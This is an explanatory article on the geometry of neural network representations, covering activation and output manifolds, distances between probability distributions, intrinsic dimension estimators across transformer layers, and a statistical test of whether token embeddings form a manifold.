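# Activation Manifolds and Output Manifolds in Neural Networks

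## What activation manifolds and output manifolds are

A neural network computes its output in stages, and its state at each stage is a list of numbers. Researchers can record these lists for many inputs and treat each list as the coordinates of a point. Points from related inputs tend to lie near a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This curve or surface is called an activation manifold if the points come from inside the network, and an output manifold if they come from its outputs, which for a language model are lists of probabilities.

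In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report that questions whose answer is a day of the week give points that lie around a loop in both activation space and output space. People who study how networks organise information are interested in shapes like this because a position along the curve often corresponds to something we can name, such as a date, a length or a colour.

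### From text to stored points

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector: an attention update, which draws on the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward update, which depends on the vector at that position alone. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as

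h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

where h(ℓ) is the activation vector after layer ℓ at one token position. The running vector that collects all these additions is the residual stream.

After the last layer, the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This produces the output distribution, which assigns every token a positive probability of coming next, with the probabilities summing to one. The models that Lombardo and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

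The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows the common LLaMA design, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of twenty tokens therefore yields 640 activation vectors, one per layer and position. It also yields twenty output distributions, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position. Only the last position can use the whole prompt, since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. For that reason, many studies record only the last position.

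A researcher stores activations by running the network over a set of texts and copying out the vectors it computes. Lombardo and colleagues did this in batches for every layer and token in a sample of 16 million tokens. A full copy would take up about four terabytes at the sizes given above and two bytes per number. A study of a single concept needs much less storage. The weekday task of Wurgaft and colleagues has 49 questions, so storing activations from one layer and one position produces a table of 49 rows.

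Once the table exists, researchers can analyze it without the network, using any method for describing clouds of points. But the table shows only correlations. To find out whether a shape affects the output, a researcher has to run the network again and change its activation vectors during the run, a procedure called steering.

### Dimension, curvature and distance on a circle

Suppose a set of activation vectors lies on a circle of radius 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The ambient dimension is 4,096, the number of coordinates in each vector. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on the circle.

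Curvature measures how much a curve's direction changes per unit of distance along it. A circle's curvature is one divided by its radius, so a larger circle curves less. A straight line has zero curvature.

The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two points on the circle is measured across the inside, while the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the circle. The two are nearly equal for points close together, but the straight line increasingly understates the distance along the curve as the points move apart. For neighbours among seven evenly spaced points, the straight-line distance is 0.868 and the geodesic distance is 0.898. For opposite points, they are 2 and π (about 3.14). The straight line between opposite points also passes through the centre of the circle, where there are no data.

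Because straight-line and geodesic distances agree closely over short steps, one can estimate the geodesic distance between stored points by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the links along the shortest route. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, did this with ten neighbours per point for activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the years 1900 to 1999. They started from the average point for 1900 and ranked the others by distance along the links. The rank correlation with the true order of the years was above 0.99.

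### Tools for describing a cloud of points

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions span a flat subspace that holds most of the variation, and most pictures of activation manifolds show two or three of them. PCA counts flat directions and does not measure intrinsic dimension, so it returns two for a circle and three for a corkscrew, though both are one-dimensional curves. Bends in the manifold can also be missing from a picture that shows only a few components. Modell and colleagues found that activations for days and months, which look like circles in two components, weave up and down through a third.

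A centroid is the average of all the points that share a label, such as every activation vector recorded where the correct answer is "Wednesday". Averaging removes differences in wording unrelated to the label. Averaging works well when each group covers a short stretch of the curve, but if a group is spread evenly over half a circle of radius 1, its centroid lies only 0.64 from the centre, well inside the curve.

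A linear probe is a regression that estimates a known quantity from a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries plus a constant. Researchers fit the weights and the constant on some activation vectors, then test the fit on others. A probe that works shows that the information is present in an easily accessible form, but not whether later layers use it.

The use of probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a network encodes each concept as a direction in activation space. Modell and colleagues describe an activation vector as a sum over the few features present in the input, where each feature contributes a direction of length one multiplied by a strength. The directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a probe can pick out one feature with little interference from the others, and a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold many more than 4,096 features.

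In the strict version of the linear hypothesis, each feature has one fixed direction and only its strength varies. This suits a feature that is either present or absent, such as whether a text is in Arabic, but it suits colour less well because a colour also has a hue. A wider version, which Modell and colleagues adapt from earlier work, gives each feature a small subspace and lets the direction move within it as the value changes. The direction then traces out a path or surface, which is a manifold. On this reading, manifolds extend the linear hypothesis, and papers that treat the two as opposed are usually referring to the strict version. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an essay from a company that researches the internals of networks, acknowledges in a note that "linear" has several principled definitions and that some of them allow curved geometry.

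Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for finding such directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that converts an activation vector into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as the sum of the corresponding directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the directions so that the rebuilt vector closely matches the original while few strengths are nonzero. This training takes a good deal of computing, so public collections are useful. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models at five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

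### How a curve can be linearly readable

A linear probe can work even when the representation is curved. Modell and colleagues give a simple example in which the point (√(1−z²), z) in a plane represents a quantity z between 0 and 1. For z = 0.6, the point is (0.8, 0.6). As z goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along a quarter of a circle, and a probe that returns the second coordinate recovers z exactly.

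We also learn little about distance from the probe's success. The point moves 0.10 along the arc as z goes from 0 to 0.1, but 0.45 as z goes from 0.9 to 1. A researcher who had only the probe would think those steps were equal.

When the points form a full circle, no single linear probe can return the angle, because the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero while the points move smoothly. Two probes can return its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle. The whole circle lies in a two-dimensional plane within the 4,096-dimensional space. So a manifold may well be both curved and linearly readable, since "curved" describes the shape of the points inside a small flat subspace and "linearly readable" describes what a weighted sum can extract from them.

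Modell and colleagues suggest that a network bends a quantity that would fit on a straight segment because the bend widens the range of functions the next layer can compute with a weighted sum. If z runs from 0 to 1 along a straight segment, every weighted sum is a straight-line function of z, and no threshold on it can separate middle values from both extremes. If the network instead stores z and z² as two coordinates, the points form a parabola. The difference z − z² is then zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle, so a threshold isolates the middle. Each further power of z requires another dimension and allows another family of functions. Modell and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. It is a plausible explanation of why trained networks look as they do, but it has not been demonstrated.

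### Why probabilities need their own distances

Output distributions also form a cloud of points. These points lie in the probability simplex, which is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With three possible outcomes, the simplex is a filled triangle, and each corner gives one outcome a probability of one.

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of change in this space. With two possible outcomes, the distance is the same whether the probability of one rises from 0.50 to 0.51 or from 0.001 to 0.011, but the first change is minor and the second makes a rare outcome eleven times as likely.

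The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome and averages these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities in the first distribution. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how far steering moves a model's output. KL divergence is zero only for identical distributions, and it is infinite if the second distribution rules out an outcome the first allows. It is not a proper distance, because it does not obey the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and because it is not symmetric. From (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to an even three-way split it is 0.460, and in the other direction it is 0.511.

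The other common measures start from the overlap between two distributions. To compute it, we multiply the two probabilities of each outcome, take the square root of each product, and add up the results. For p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the overlap is √0.08 + √0.08 + √0.01 ≈ 0.283 + 0.283 + 0.1 = 0.666. The overlap ranges from 0, when the distributions have no outcome in common, to 1, when they are identical.

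| Measure | Formula | Value for p and q | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 1.456 | infinite |
| Hellinger distance | √(1 − overlap) | 0.578 | 1 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | −ln(overlap) | 0.407 | infinite |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 2 arccos(overlap) | 1.685 | π |

The squares of the square roots are the probabilities, which sum to one, so the list of square roots is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, double the square roots and obtain a sphere of radius 2. The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the arc between two points on that larger sphere, here 1.685. The straight chord between the same points measures 1.635. Under the convention of Wurgaft and colleagues, the Hellinger distance is that chord divided by 2√2, or 0.578. Miyamoto and colleagues leave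 out a factor of 1/√2 and would get 0.818 for this pair. The Fisher–Rao and Hellinger distances are both proper distances.

The Bhattacharyya distance is not a true metric because it violates the triangle inequality. The distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are infinitely far apart by this measure, but each is only 0.347 from (0.5, 0.5). KL divergence is more closely related to the sphere's geometry, since for nearby distributions it approaches half the squared Fisher–Rao distance. Even for p and q, which are not close, half the squared distance is 1.42, while the KL divergence is 1.46.

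A theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov gives a deeper reason to prefer this family of distances. Chentsov proved that, up to an overall scale, the metric behind the Fisher–Rao distance is the only one unaffected by all changes of description that preserve statistical information. Suppose the first outcome in the example is a word that the model can spell in two ways, with equal probability for each. Counting the spellings separately gives four outcomes instead of three but adds no statistical information. The straight-line distance between p and q drops from 0.990 to 0.857, while the overlap, and therefore the Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distances, stay the same.

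Activation vectors have no such privileged distance. Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a hidden layer, undo it in the weights that follow, and leave every output unchanged. For example, doubling one coordinate and halving the weights applied to it can turn a circle of activations into an ellipse. Such transformations preserve intrinsic dimension, the order of points along a curve, whether a curve forms a closed loop, and what a linear probe can read, but they can change lengths, angles and the ranking of PCA components.

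Claims about distances on an activation manifold depend partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce, though these do not seem to be arbitrary in practice. In a single-author preprint, Picozzi gave the same texts to ten language models and checked whether the models ranked pairs of texts by distance in the same order. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances between outputs and 0.62 for distances between mid-layer activations. Even the lower correlation suggests that the models share a good deal of geometry.

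The Fisher–Rao distance is a geodesic distance, but its shortest paths can pass anywhere in the simplex and need not stay near any output manifold. For example, if r = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) is a third distribution, the Hellinger distance between any two of p, q and r is 0.578, so by that measure none is between the other two. But if a model's outputs pass from p through q to r as the input changes, the path along the output manifold from p to r is at least 1.156 long, twice the direct distance. One measures this length by adding up many short Hellinger steps along the curve.

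### What researchers mean by "manifold"

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same dimension everywhere. A circle and the surface of a ball are manifolds, but a figure of eight and a branching tree are not, because they don't look flat at the points where their lines cross or branch. The full probability simplex has edges and corners, so Wurgaft and colleagues use only its interior, where every probability is above zero.

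Most papers on neural networks use "manifold" more loosely than the strict definition allows. Modell and colleagues apply "representation manifold" to any shape that matches the structure of a feature, including a handful of separate points or a branching hierarchy. Activation vectors also lie near a curve but rarely on it, because each vector encodes much other information about its input. "Activation manifold" therefore usually means a low-dimensional shape that describes the recorded points well, and researchers seldom claim that it meets the strict definition.

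Wurgaft and colleagues usually call the curve or surface through output distributions a "behavior manifold", but in one caption they call it an "output manifold".

The loose usage does little harm as long as one remembers that the researcher added the smooth curve through the seven weekday centroids. A flexible curve can pass through any seven points in any order, so a good fit to the centroids is not evidence of a manifold. The evidence has to come from something the fit did not use, such as where new inputs fall or what the network does when someone moves its activations along the curve.

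## How many dimensions the activations fill at each layer

PCA overstates the dimension of anything curved, so researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. They repeat the estimate at every layer to see how the dimension changes through the network.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN, a widely used estimator, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it uses the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second-nearest.

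Suppose that the points fill d dimensions and that their density is uniform out to the second neighbour. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, m^−d. This is also the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ is at least m. The chance that the ratio is below m is therefore 1 − m^−d, and differentiating this gives the probability density of the ratio:

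f(m) = d·m^−(d+1), for m ≥ 1

The density of the points has dropped out, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios.

To estimate d from N points, we choose the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. If we treat the ratios as independent, the logarithm of their joint probability is N ln d − (d+1) Σ ln mᵢ. Its derivative with respect to d is N/d − Σ ln mᵢ, and setting this to zero gives

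d = N / Σ ln mᵢ

For example, take five points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.05, 1.4 and 1.3. Their natural logarithms are 0.0953, 0.1823, 0.0488, 0.3365 and 0.2624, which add up to 0.925, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.925, or about 5.4. Smaller ratios mean a higher dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. The median ratio is 2 on a curve and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

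Five points are far too few in practice. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) replaces N with N − 1 to remove a small upward bias, which lowers the estimate here to 4.3. Its formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 11. With 10,000 points, the correction is negligible and the sampling error is about 1% if the assumptions hold.

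Facco and colleagues instead fit d as the slope of a line through the sorted ratios, leaving out the largest 10%. Their estimate was 2.01 for 2,500 points from a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. Leaving out the largest ratios made little difference there, but it raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16 on a 20-dimensional dataset with extreme outliers.

### Farther neighbours and the choice of scale

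TwoNN uses only the shortest distances in the data, which noise distorts most. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added random noise to every coordinate. A single number determines each point's place on the spiral, so the true dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99.

Their remedy is GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, which compares the distances to two neighbours farther away. Most users take the k-th and the 2k-th neighbour. Under the same assumption of uniform density, the ratio m of these distances has the density

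f(m) = d·(m^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k)·m^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B(k,k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. With k = 1, this is the TwoNN formula. For larger k no simple formula gives the best d, so a computer searches for it. The idea is easy to follow, though. A ball with twice as many points has about twice the volume, so its radius is larger by a factor of about 2^(1/d). If the 32nd neighbour is 10 units away and the 64th is 10.7 units away, d is roughly ln 2 / ln 1.07, or about 10.

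Using farther neighbours also causes problems. The density has to be uniform over a larger region, which *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, a 2024 paper on choosing neighbourhood sizes, describes as a trade-off against robustness to noise. A larger region also includes more of the manifold's curvature.

The estimate therefore depends on the scale. Facco and colleagues showed this with points on a flat plane, adding a little noise in 20 other directions. They varied the scale by changing the number of points, since neighbours are closer together in a larger sample. The estimate stayed near 2 for samples of around 1,000 points and rose with larger samples, as the distances between neighbours shrank to the size of the noise. Researchers usually look for a plateau like this one, a range of scales over which the estimate barely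 changes.

Rescaling a layer's coordinates can also shift the estimate, because it can change which points are nearest neighbours in a finite sample.

### A peak in the early and middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues applied GRIDE to five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. They took 50,000 sequences of twenty tokens from each of three corpora (a collection of novels, Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, a large mixed collection), split each set into five partitions of 10,000, and recorded the last token's activation vector at every layer. They chose k by eye for each model and corpus, from the range where the estimate levelled off. It was usually around 32, and halving or doubling it changed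 the results little.

The estimated dimension was on the order of ten in every model, hundreds of times smaller than the number of stored coordinates. In four of the models, it began rising to a peak at around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the final layer, which was lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

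The peak depends on what the network has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffled text is, if anything, more varied than ordinary text, so the peak does not simply reflect variety in the input. They also measured Pythia at different stages of training and found that the dimension grew at all layers and the peak became more pronounced. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tried.

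### What else changes at the peak

Two layers can have the same dimension but arrange the texts differently, so Cheng and colleagues compared layers using a measure called information imbalance. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A and then that neighbour's rank by distance from the same text in layer B. The imbalance from A to B is the average of these ranks multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of texts. It is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also near neighbours in B, and about 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1, the threshold below which Cheng and colleagues treat one layer as containing most of the information in another.

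The imbalance from one layer to another can differ from the imbalance in the reverse direction. Suppose layer A stores each text as a position on a map, and layer B stores only the longitude. Points that are close on the map have similar longitudes, so the imbalance from A to B is low. But two points with the same longitude may be thousands of kilometres apart, so the imbalance from B to A is high.

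Imbalance towards the first layer was also high at the dimension peak, so texts that were neighbours at the peak had not been neighbours at the input. The peak layers also predicted fewer of the layers after them. But imbalance between models was low where their peaks overlapped, which suggests that the models arrange texts similarly at that stage. It was also low in places outside the peaks, so such agreement does not require a high dimension.

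To find out what information the layers held, Cheng and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes. In two tasks, the probes predicted surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 listed words it contained. Accuracy on both fell through the peak, although it tended to recover in later layers on the word task. In three other tasks, the probes had to detect whether someone had swapped two adjacent words, reversed the order of two clauses, or replaced a noun or verb with a random one. Accuracy on these generally reached or came close to its highest level within the peak. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments also reached their full accuracy there.

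In OPT, the dimension peaks about ten layers later than in the other models, and probe accuracy also changes later. The changes in accuracy therefore seem to follow the dimension rather than a fixed depth in the network. This evidence is still correlational, and Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or constrain their dimension.

Their claim that an earlier peak is associated with better prediction has weaker support. Across fifteen combinations of model and corpus, the model's average prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the start of the peak (p = 0.01) and −0.46 with its height (p = 0.09). But the fifteen combinations involve only five models, so they are not independent observations.

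### Two accounts of where meaning appears

An earlier paper, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), used TwoNN to estimate dimension in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In the three protein models, from smallest to largest, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, then dropped to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers. In the image models, the peaks were 25, 28 and 32, followed by a minimum of about 22. The layers after the peak were the best at grouping related proteins and images of the same class.

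Cheng and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors over all positions in a sequence and tested for meaning by checking whether a point's nearest neighbours shared its label. Cheng and colleagues used the last token's vector and tested with trained probes.

These two tests can give different answers for the same layer. A trained probe can use a few informative directions and ignore the rest. Nearest neighbours depend on every direction, so a label has to account for much of the distance between points before neighbours share it. At a high-dimensional peak, the information may be present but obscured by other variation, which the later compression may remove. Probe accuracy in the language models stayed high after the peak, which fits this explanation. But the results may also differ because proteins and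 images differ from text, and separating the two explanations would require running both tests on the same activation vectors.

### Measurements since 2024

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated the dimension of the activations at each layer of six smaller language models, using TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood estimator that draws on more neighbours. Each layer's sample had about 1,800 vectors, one for every token position in a set of Wikipedia passages. In all six models, the dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the end.

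| Model | Stored coordinates | TwoNN peak | Maximum-likelihood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Mabrok emphasises that the TwoNN peak varies only from 19 to 22 while the number of stored coordinates more than doubles. But with the other estimator, the peak is 10 to 17% higher in the larger model of each family. Cheng and colleagues also found that the peak grew with size across three Pythia models, though less than in proportion to the number of coordinates. It seems safe to say that the dimension grows much more slowly than the width of the network, but not that it is constant across language models. The absolute values from the two studies are hard to compare, since one used every token position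 and very near neighbours, and the other used last tokens and farther neighbours.

Mabrok takes the low estimates as support for a stronger hypothesis, that the activation vectors at each layer lie on a single smooth, connected manifold. TwoNN cannot test this hypothesis because it assumes the points lie on a manifold, and its formula gives a dimension for almost any set of points, whether or not they lie on one.

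Mabrok's other main test concerns the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. A theorem in the paper predicts that the share of vectors with a margin below a small threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. The fitted exponents, from 0.87 to 1.12, are close to the predicted value of 1. This is weak evidence for a manifold, because almost any smooth distribution of margins would pass the test. Doubling a small threshold roughly doubles the share below it as long as margins near zero are neither absent nor unusually common.

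The profile also changes with the prompt. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, gave Llama and Mistral models tasks with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The dimension fluctuated or rose up to about five or ten examples, then levelled off or fell. Models trained further on a task generally had lower dimensions than models given examples in the prompt but were more accurate, so a higher dimension is not a reliable sign of better performance. Janapati and Ji note that another group found the opposite ordering of dimensions.

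### Whether the dimension can really rise

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that these profiles do not track the true dimension. Nearly every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, which stretches the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor. They prove that such a map cannot raise the dimension of the data. A layer can bend a curve or collapse it to a point, but cannot turn it into a surface. The true dimension should therefore stay the same or fall from layer to layer.

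Estimates of the activations' dimension rise between layers even where the true dimension cannot. Schulte and Rügamer found this rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts. They also show that the estimators greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high. The rise means that the underestimate is not consistent across layers, which undermines a common reason for accepting it, that a consistent underestimate would still let researchers compare layers.

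This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the profiles literally, but the theorem is about the limit of vanishingly small distances, which a finite sample never reaches. A strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide has dimension 2, but with neighbours 0.01 apart it looks like a line, and the estimate is about 1. A layer that stretches the width a thousandfold turns the strip into a square, which raises the estimate to about 2 without changing the true dimension.

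The dimension of the last-token vectors can also rise because attention adds information from earlier positions. This can happen even when the dimension of the whole sequence's activations does not rise, since the theorem applies to a layer's whole input and not to the vector at a single position.

In the limit of ever smaller scales, the activations for twenty-token texts have dimension zero at every layer, because there are only finitely many such texts and a finite set of points has dimension zero. Researchers want something closer to the number of "soft" directions, Facco and colleagues' term for those in which the data vary noticeably at the scale of interest. In this sense, a dimension that rises across layers shows that the layers amplify differences that were small before or bring in information from other positions, not that they create new dimensions.

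### What one number per layer leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the dimension would leave most of the geometry unknown. A line segment, a circle and a corkscrew all have dimension 1, and a flat sheet and the surface of a ball both have dimension 2. The estimate does not show whether a curve closes into a loop, or whether the points form one connected piece or several.

A single estimate for a layer can also hide differences within it. Local dimension varies among token embeddings, and it may vary among activation vectors too. Suppose half the points lie on a curve and the other half fill 20 dimensions, with the two groups far apart. The average of ln m is then (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525, so TwoNN returns 1.9, which matches neither group's dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), which also uses GRIDE, mentions an estimator designed for several manifolds at once but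 assumes a single manifold in its own analysis.

The estimate also does not identify what the dimensions represent. Two layers can both have dimension 10 and encode different properties of the text, which is why Cheng and colleagues needed information imbalance and probes. Activations for the days of the week can form a one-dimensional loop even when the estimate for general text is about ten, because a random sample contains too few sequences about weekdays for the loop to affect the estimate.

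## A test of whether token embeddings form a manifold

Like TwoNN, many tools for drawing high-dimensional data assume that the data lie on a manifold without testing whether they do. One common tool, UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), fits a smooth surface to any cloud of points. It produces a picture even if the points don't lie near a smooth surface, though the fit may then have extremely high curvature or dimension.

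In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) treated the claim that token embeddings form a manifold as a null hypothesis, a default assumption that data can contradict. They tested the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Input embeddings are the vectors that a transformer looks up before its first layer, stored in a fixed table with one row per token. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and the other three tables have between 32,000 and 51,000 rows of 4,096 numbers.

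### Counting tokens within a radius

The test starts from one token and counts how many others lie within a distance r of it. If the tokens spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the count N grows as r to the power d, so

ln N = constant + d ln r

On logarithmic axes, the plot of the count against the radius is a straight line with slope d. On a flat sheet, for example, doubling the radius quadruples the count, so the slope is 2.

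A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so the slope should stay the same as the radius grows. If the slope changes by more than chance can explain, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token. This version of the hypothesis also rules out edges, because a ball that grows past the edge of a sheet gains points more slowly.

The argument holds only for radii below the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point in the surrounding space less than r from the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and sharp bends in a manifold make its reach small. The reach of a rolled-up sheet is at most half the gap between neighbouring turns, since a point midway between two turns is equally close to both. A large enough ball also contains points from the next turn, so the slope rises even though the sheet is smooth.

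The null hypothesis is therefore that the token embeddings lie on a manifold whose reach exceeds the radii in the test, so it cannot bend too sharply. Any such test needs a limit of this kind, because a curve that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan had already designed a test with a specified reach, but Robinson and colleagues point out that it omits the values of key constants, so nobody could use it in practice.

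Their own version computes the distance between every pair of tokens, about 1.26 billion pairs for GPT-2. It took about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor.

### Fiber bundles and rising slopes

The slope can change even when the data are regular. On a long strip 0.2 wide, a disc of radius 0.05 around a point on the centre line covers an area of about 0.008, and doubling the radius quadruples that area, so the slope is 2. At radius 1 the disc extends past both sides of the strip and covers an area of about 0.4 within it. Doubling the radius again only doubles the area covered, so the slope is now 1.

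The strip is a simple fiber bundle, a space made by attaching a copy of one space, the fiber, to every point of another, the base. The strip's length is the base and its width is the fiber. In data, the base often corresponds to the signal and the fiber to small-scale noise, though data without noise can also vary on two scales.

Robinson and colleagues prove a theorem about how volume grows in such a space T with base S. Up to some radius ρ, the volume within r of a point grows like r^(dim T). Beyond ρ, the added volume grows no faster than (r − ρ)^(dim S). Since the base has fewer dimensions than the whole space, they conclude that the slope can only fall as the radius increases. Once a growing ball spans the thin directions, it can expand only along the others, and it meets no new directions because the fiber is the same everywhere.

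If the slope rises, we therefore reject the fiber bundle hypothesis too. Suppose a thin wire is joined to a flat sheet, and we grow a ball around a point on the wire one unit from the sheet. The slope is 1 until the ball touches the sheet, then rises because the ball starts to take in points in two dimensions. The join is a singularity, where the space does not look flat however closely we zoom in.

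The theorem applies to radii small enough that the density of points barely changes. In a finite table, the density may change more over the radii measured. A token in a sparse region next to a dense one would also show a rising slope, even if both regions were on the same flat sheet.

### Three tokens from GPT-2

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the test by plotting the counts for the tokens #, ¢ and $ in GPT-2 at distances of around 3.6 to 4.0.

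The curve for # is close to a straight line with a slope of about 53. At that slope, increasing the radius by 1.3% doubles the count. The test does not reject anything here, but this does not show that the neighborhood of # is a manifold, because the data may be too few or too noisy to reveal an irregularity.

The slope for ¢ falls at a radius of about 3.9, so the test rejects the manifold hypothesis but not the fiber bundle hypothesis. The slope for $ changes twice, at radii of 3.8 and 4.0. The first change contradicts the manifold hypothesis. The second is a rise, which also contradicts the fiber bundle hypothesis.

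These examples show how to read the curves, but they are not among the paper's findings. None of the three tokens has a p-value below 0.001, the threshold Robinson and colleagues use for their results. The p-value is the probability of a slope change at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

### Results in four models

In all four models, the test rejects a low-curvature manifold at some tokens. Each token has two dimension estimates, from the slopes at smaller and larger radii, and the table gives the median of each.

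| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fiber bundle rejected, larger radii | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

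Rejections affect only about one token in a thousand, which is close to what chance would produce, though Robinson and colleagues describe them as frequent. With one test per token at a threshold of 0.001, we should expect about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral if every null hypothesis is true.

How much this matters depends on whether the p-values already account for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues say that the smallest p-value for each model does, but they don't describe the correction, and the same values appear in their token-by-token lists. If the lists are uncorrected, many of the tokens on them could be false positives. As a worst case, we can assume they are uncorrected and apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Seven tokens then stay below 0.05: two in GPT-2 ("Xan" and "chemist"), three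 in Llemma, and one each in Mistral and Pythia. In the fiber bundle test, only "Xan" stays below 0.05.

One real failure is enough to rule out a low-curvature manifold for a whole table, so the paper's main conclusion is better supported than its lists of irregular tokens. The case against fiber bundles is weaker, because 172 of the 195 manifold rejections are compatible with a fiber bundle, including all 54 in Pythia. This matters for activation manifolds, since a curve with noise around it is more like the strip than like a bare curve.

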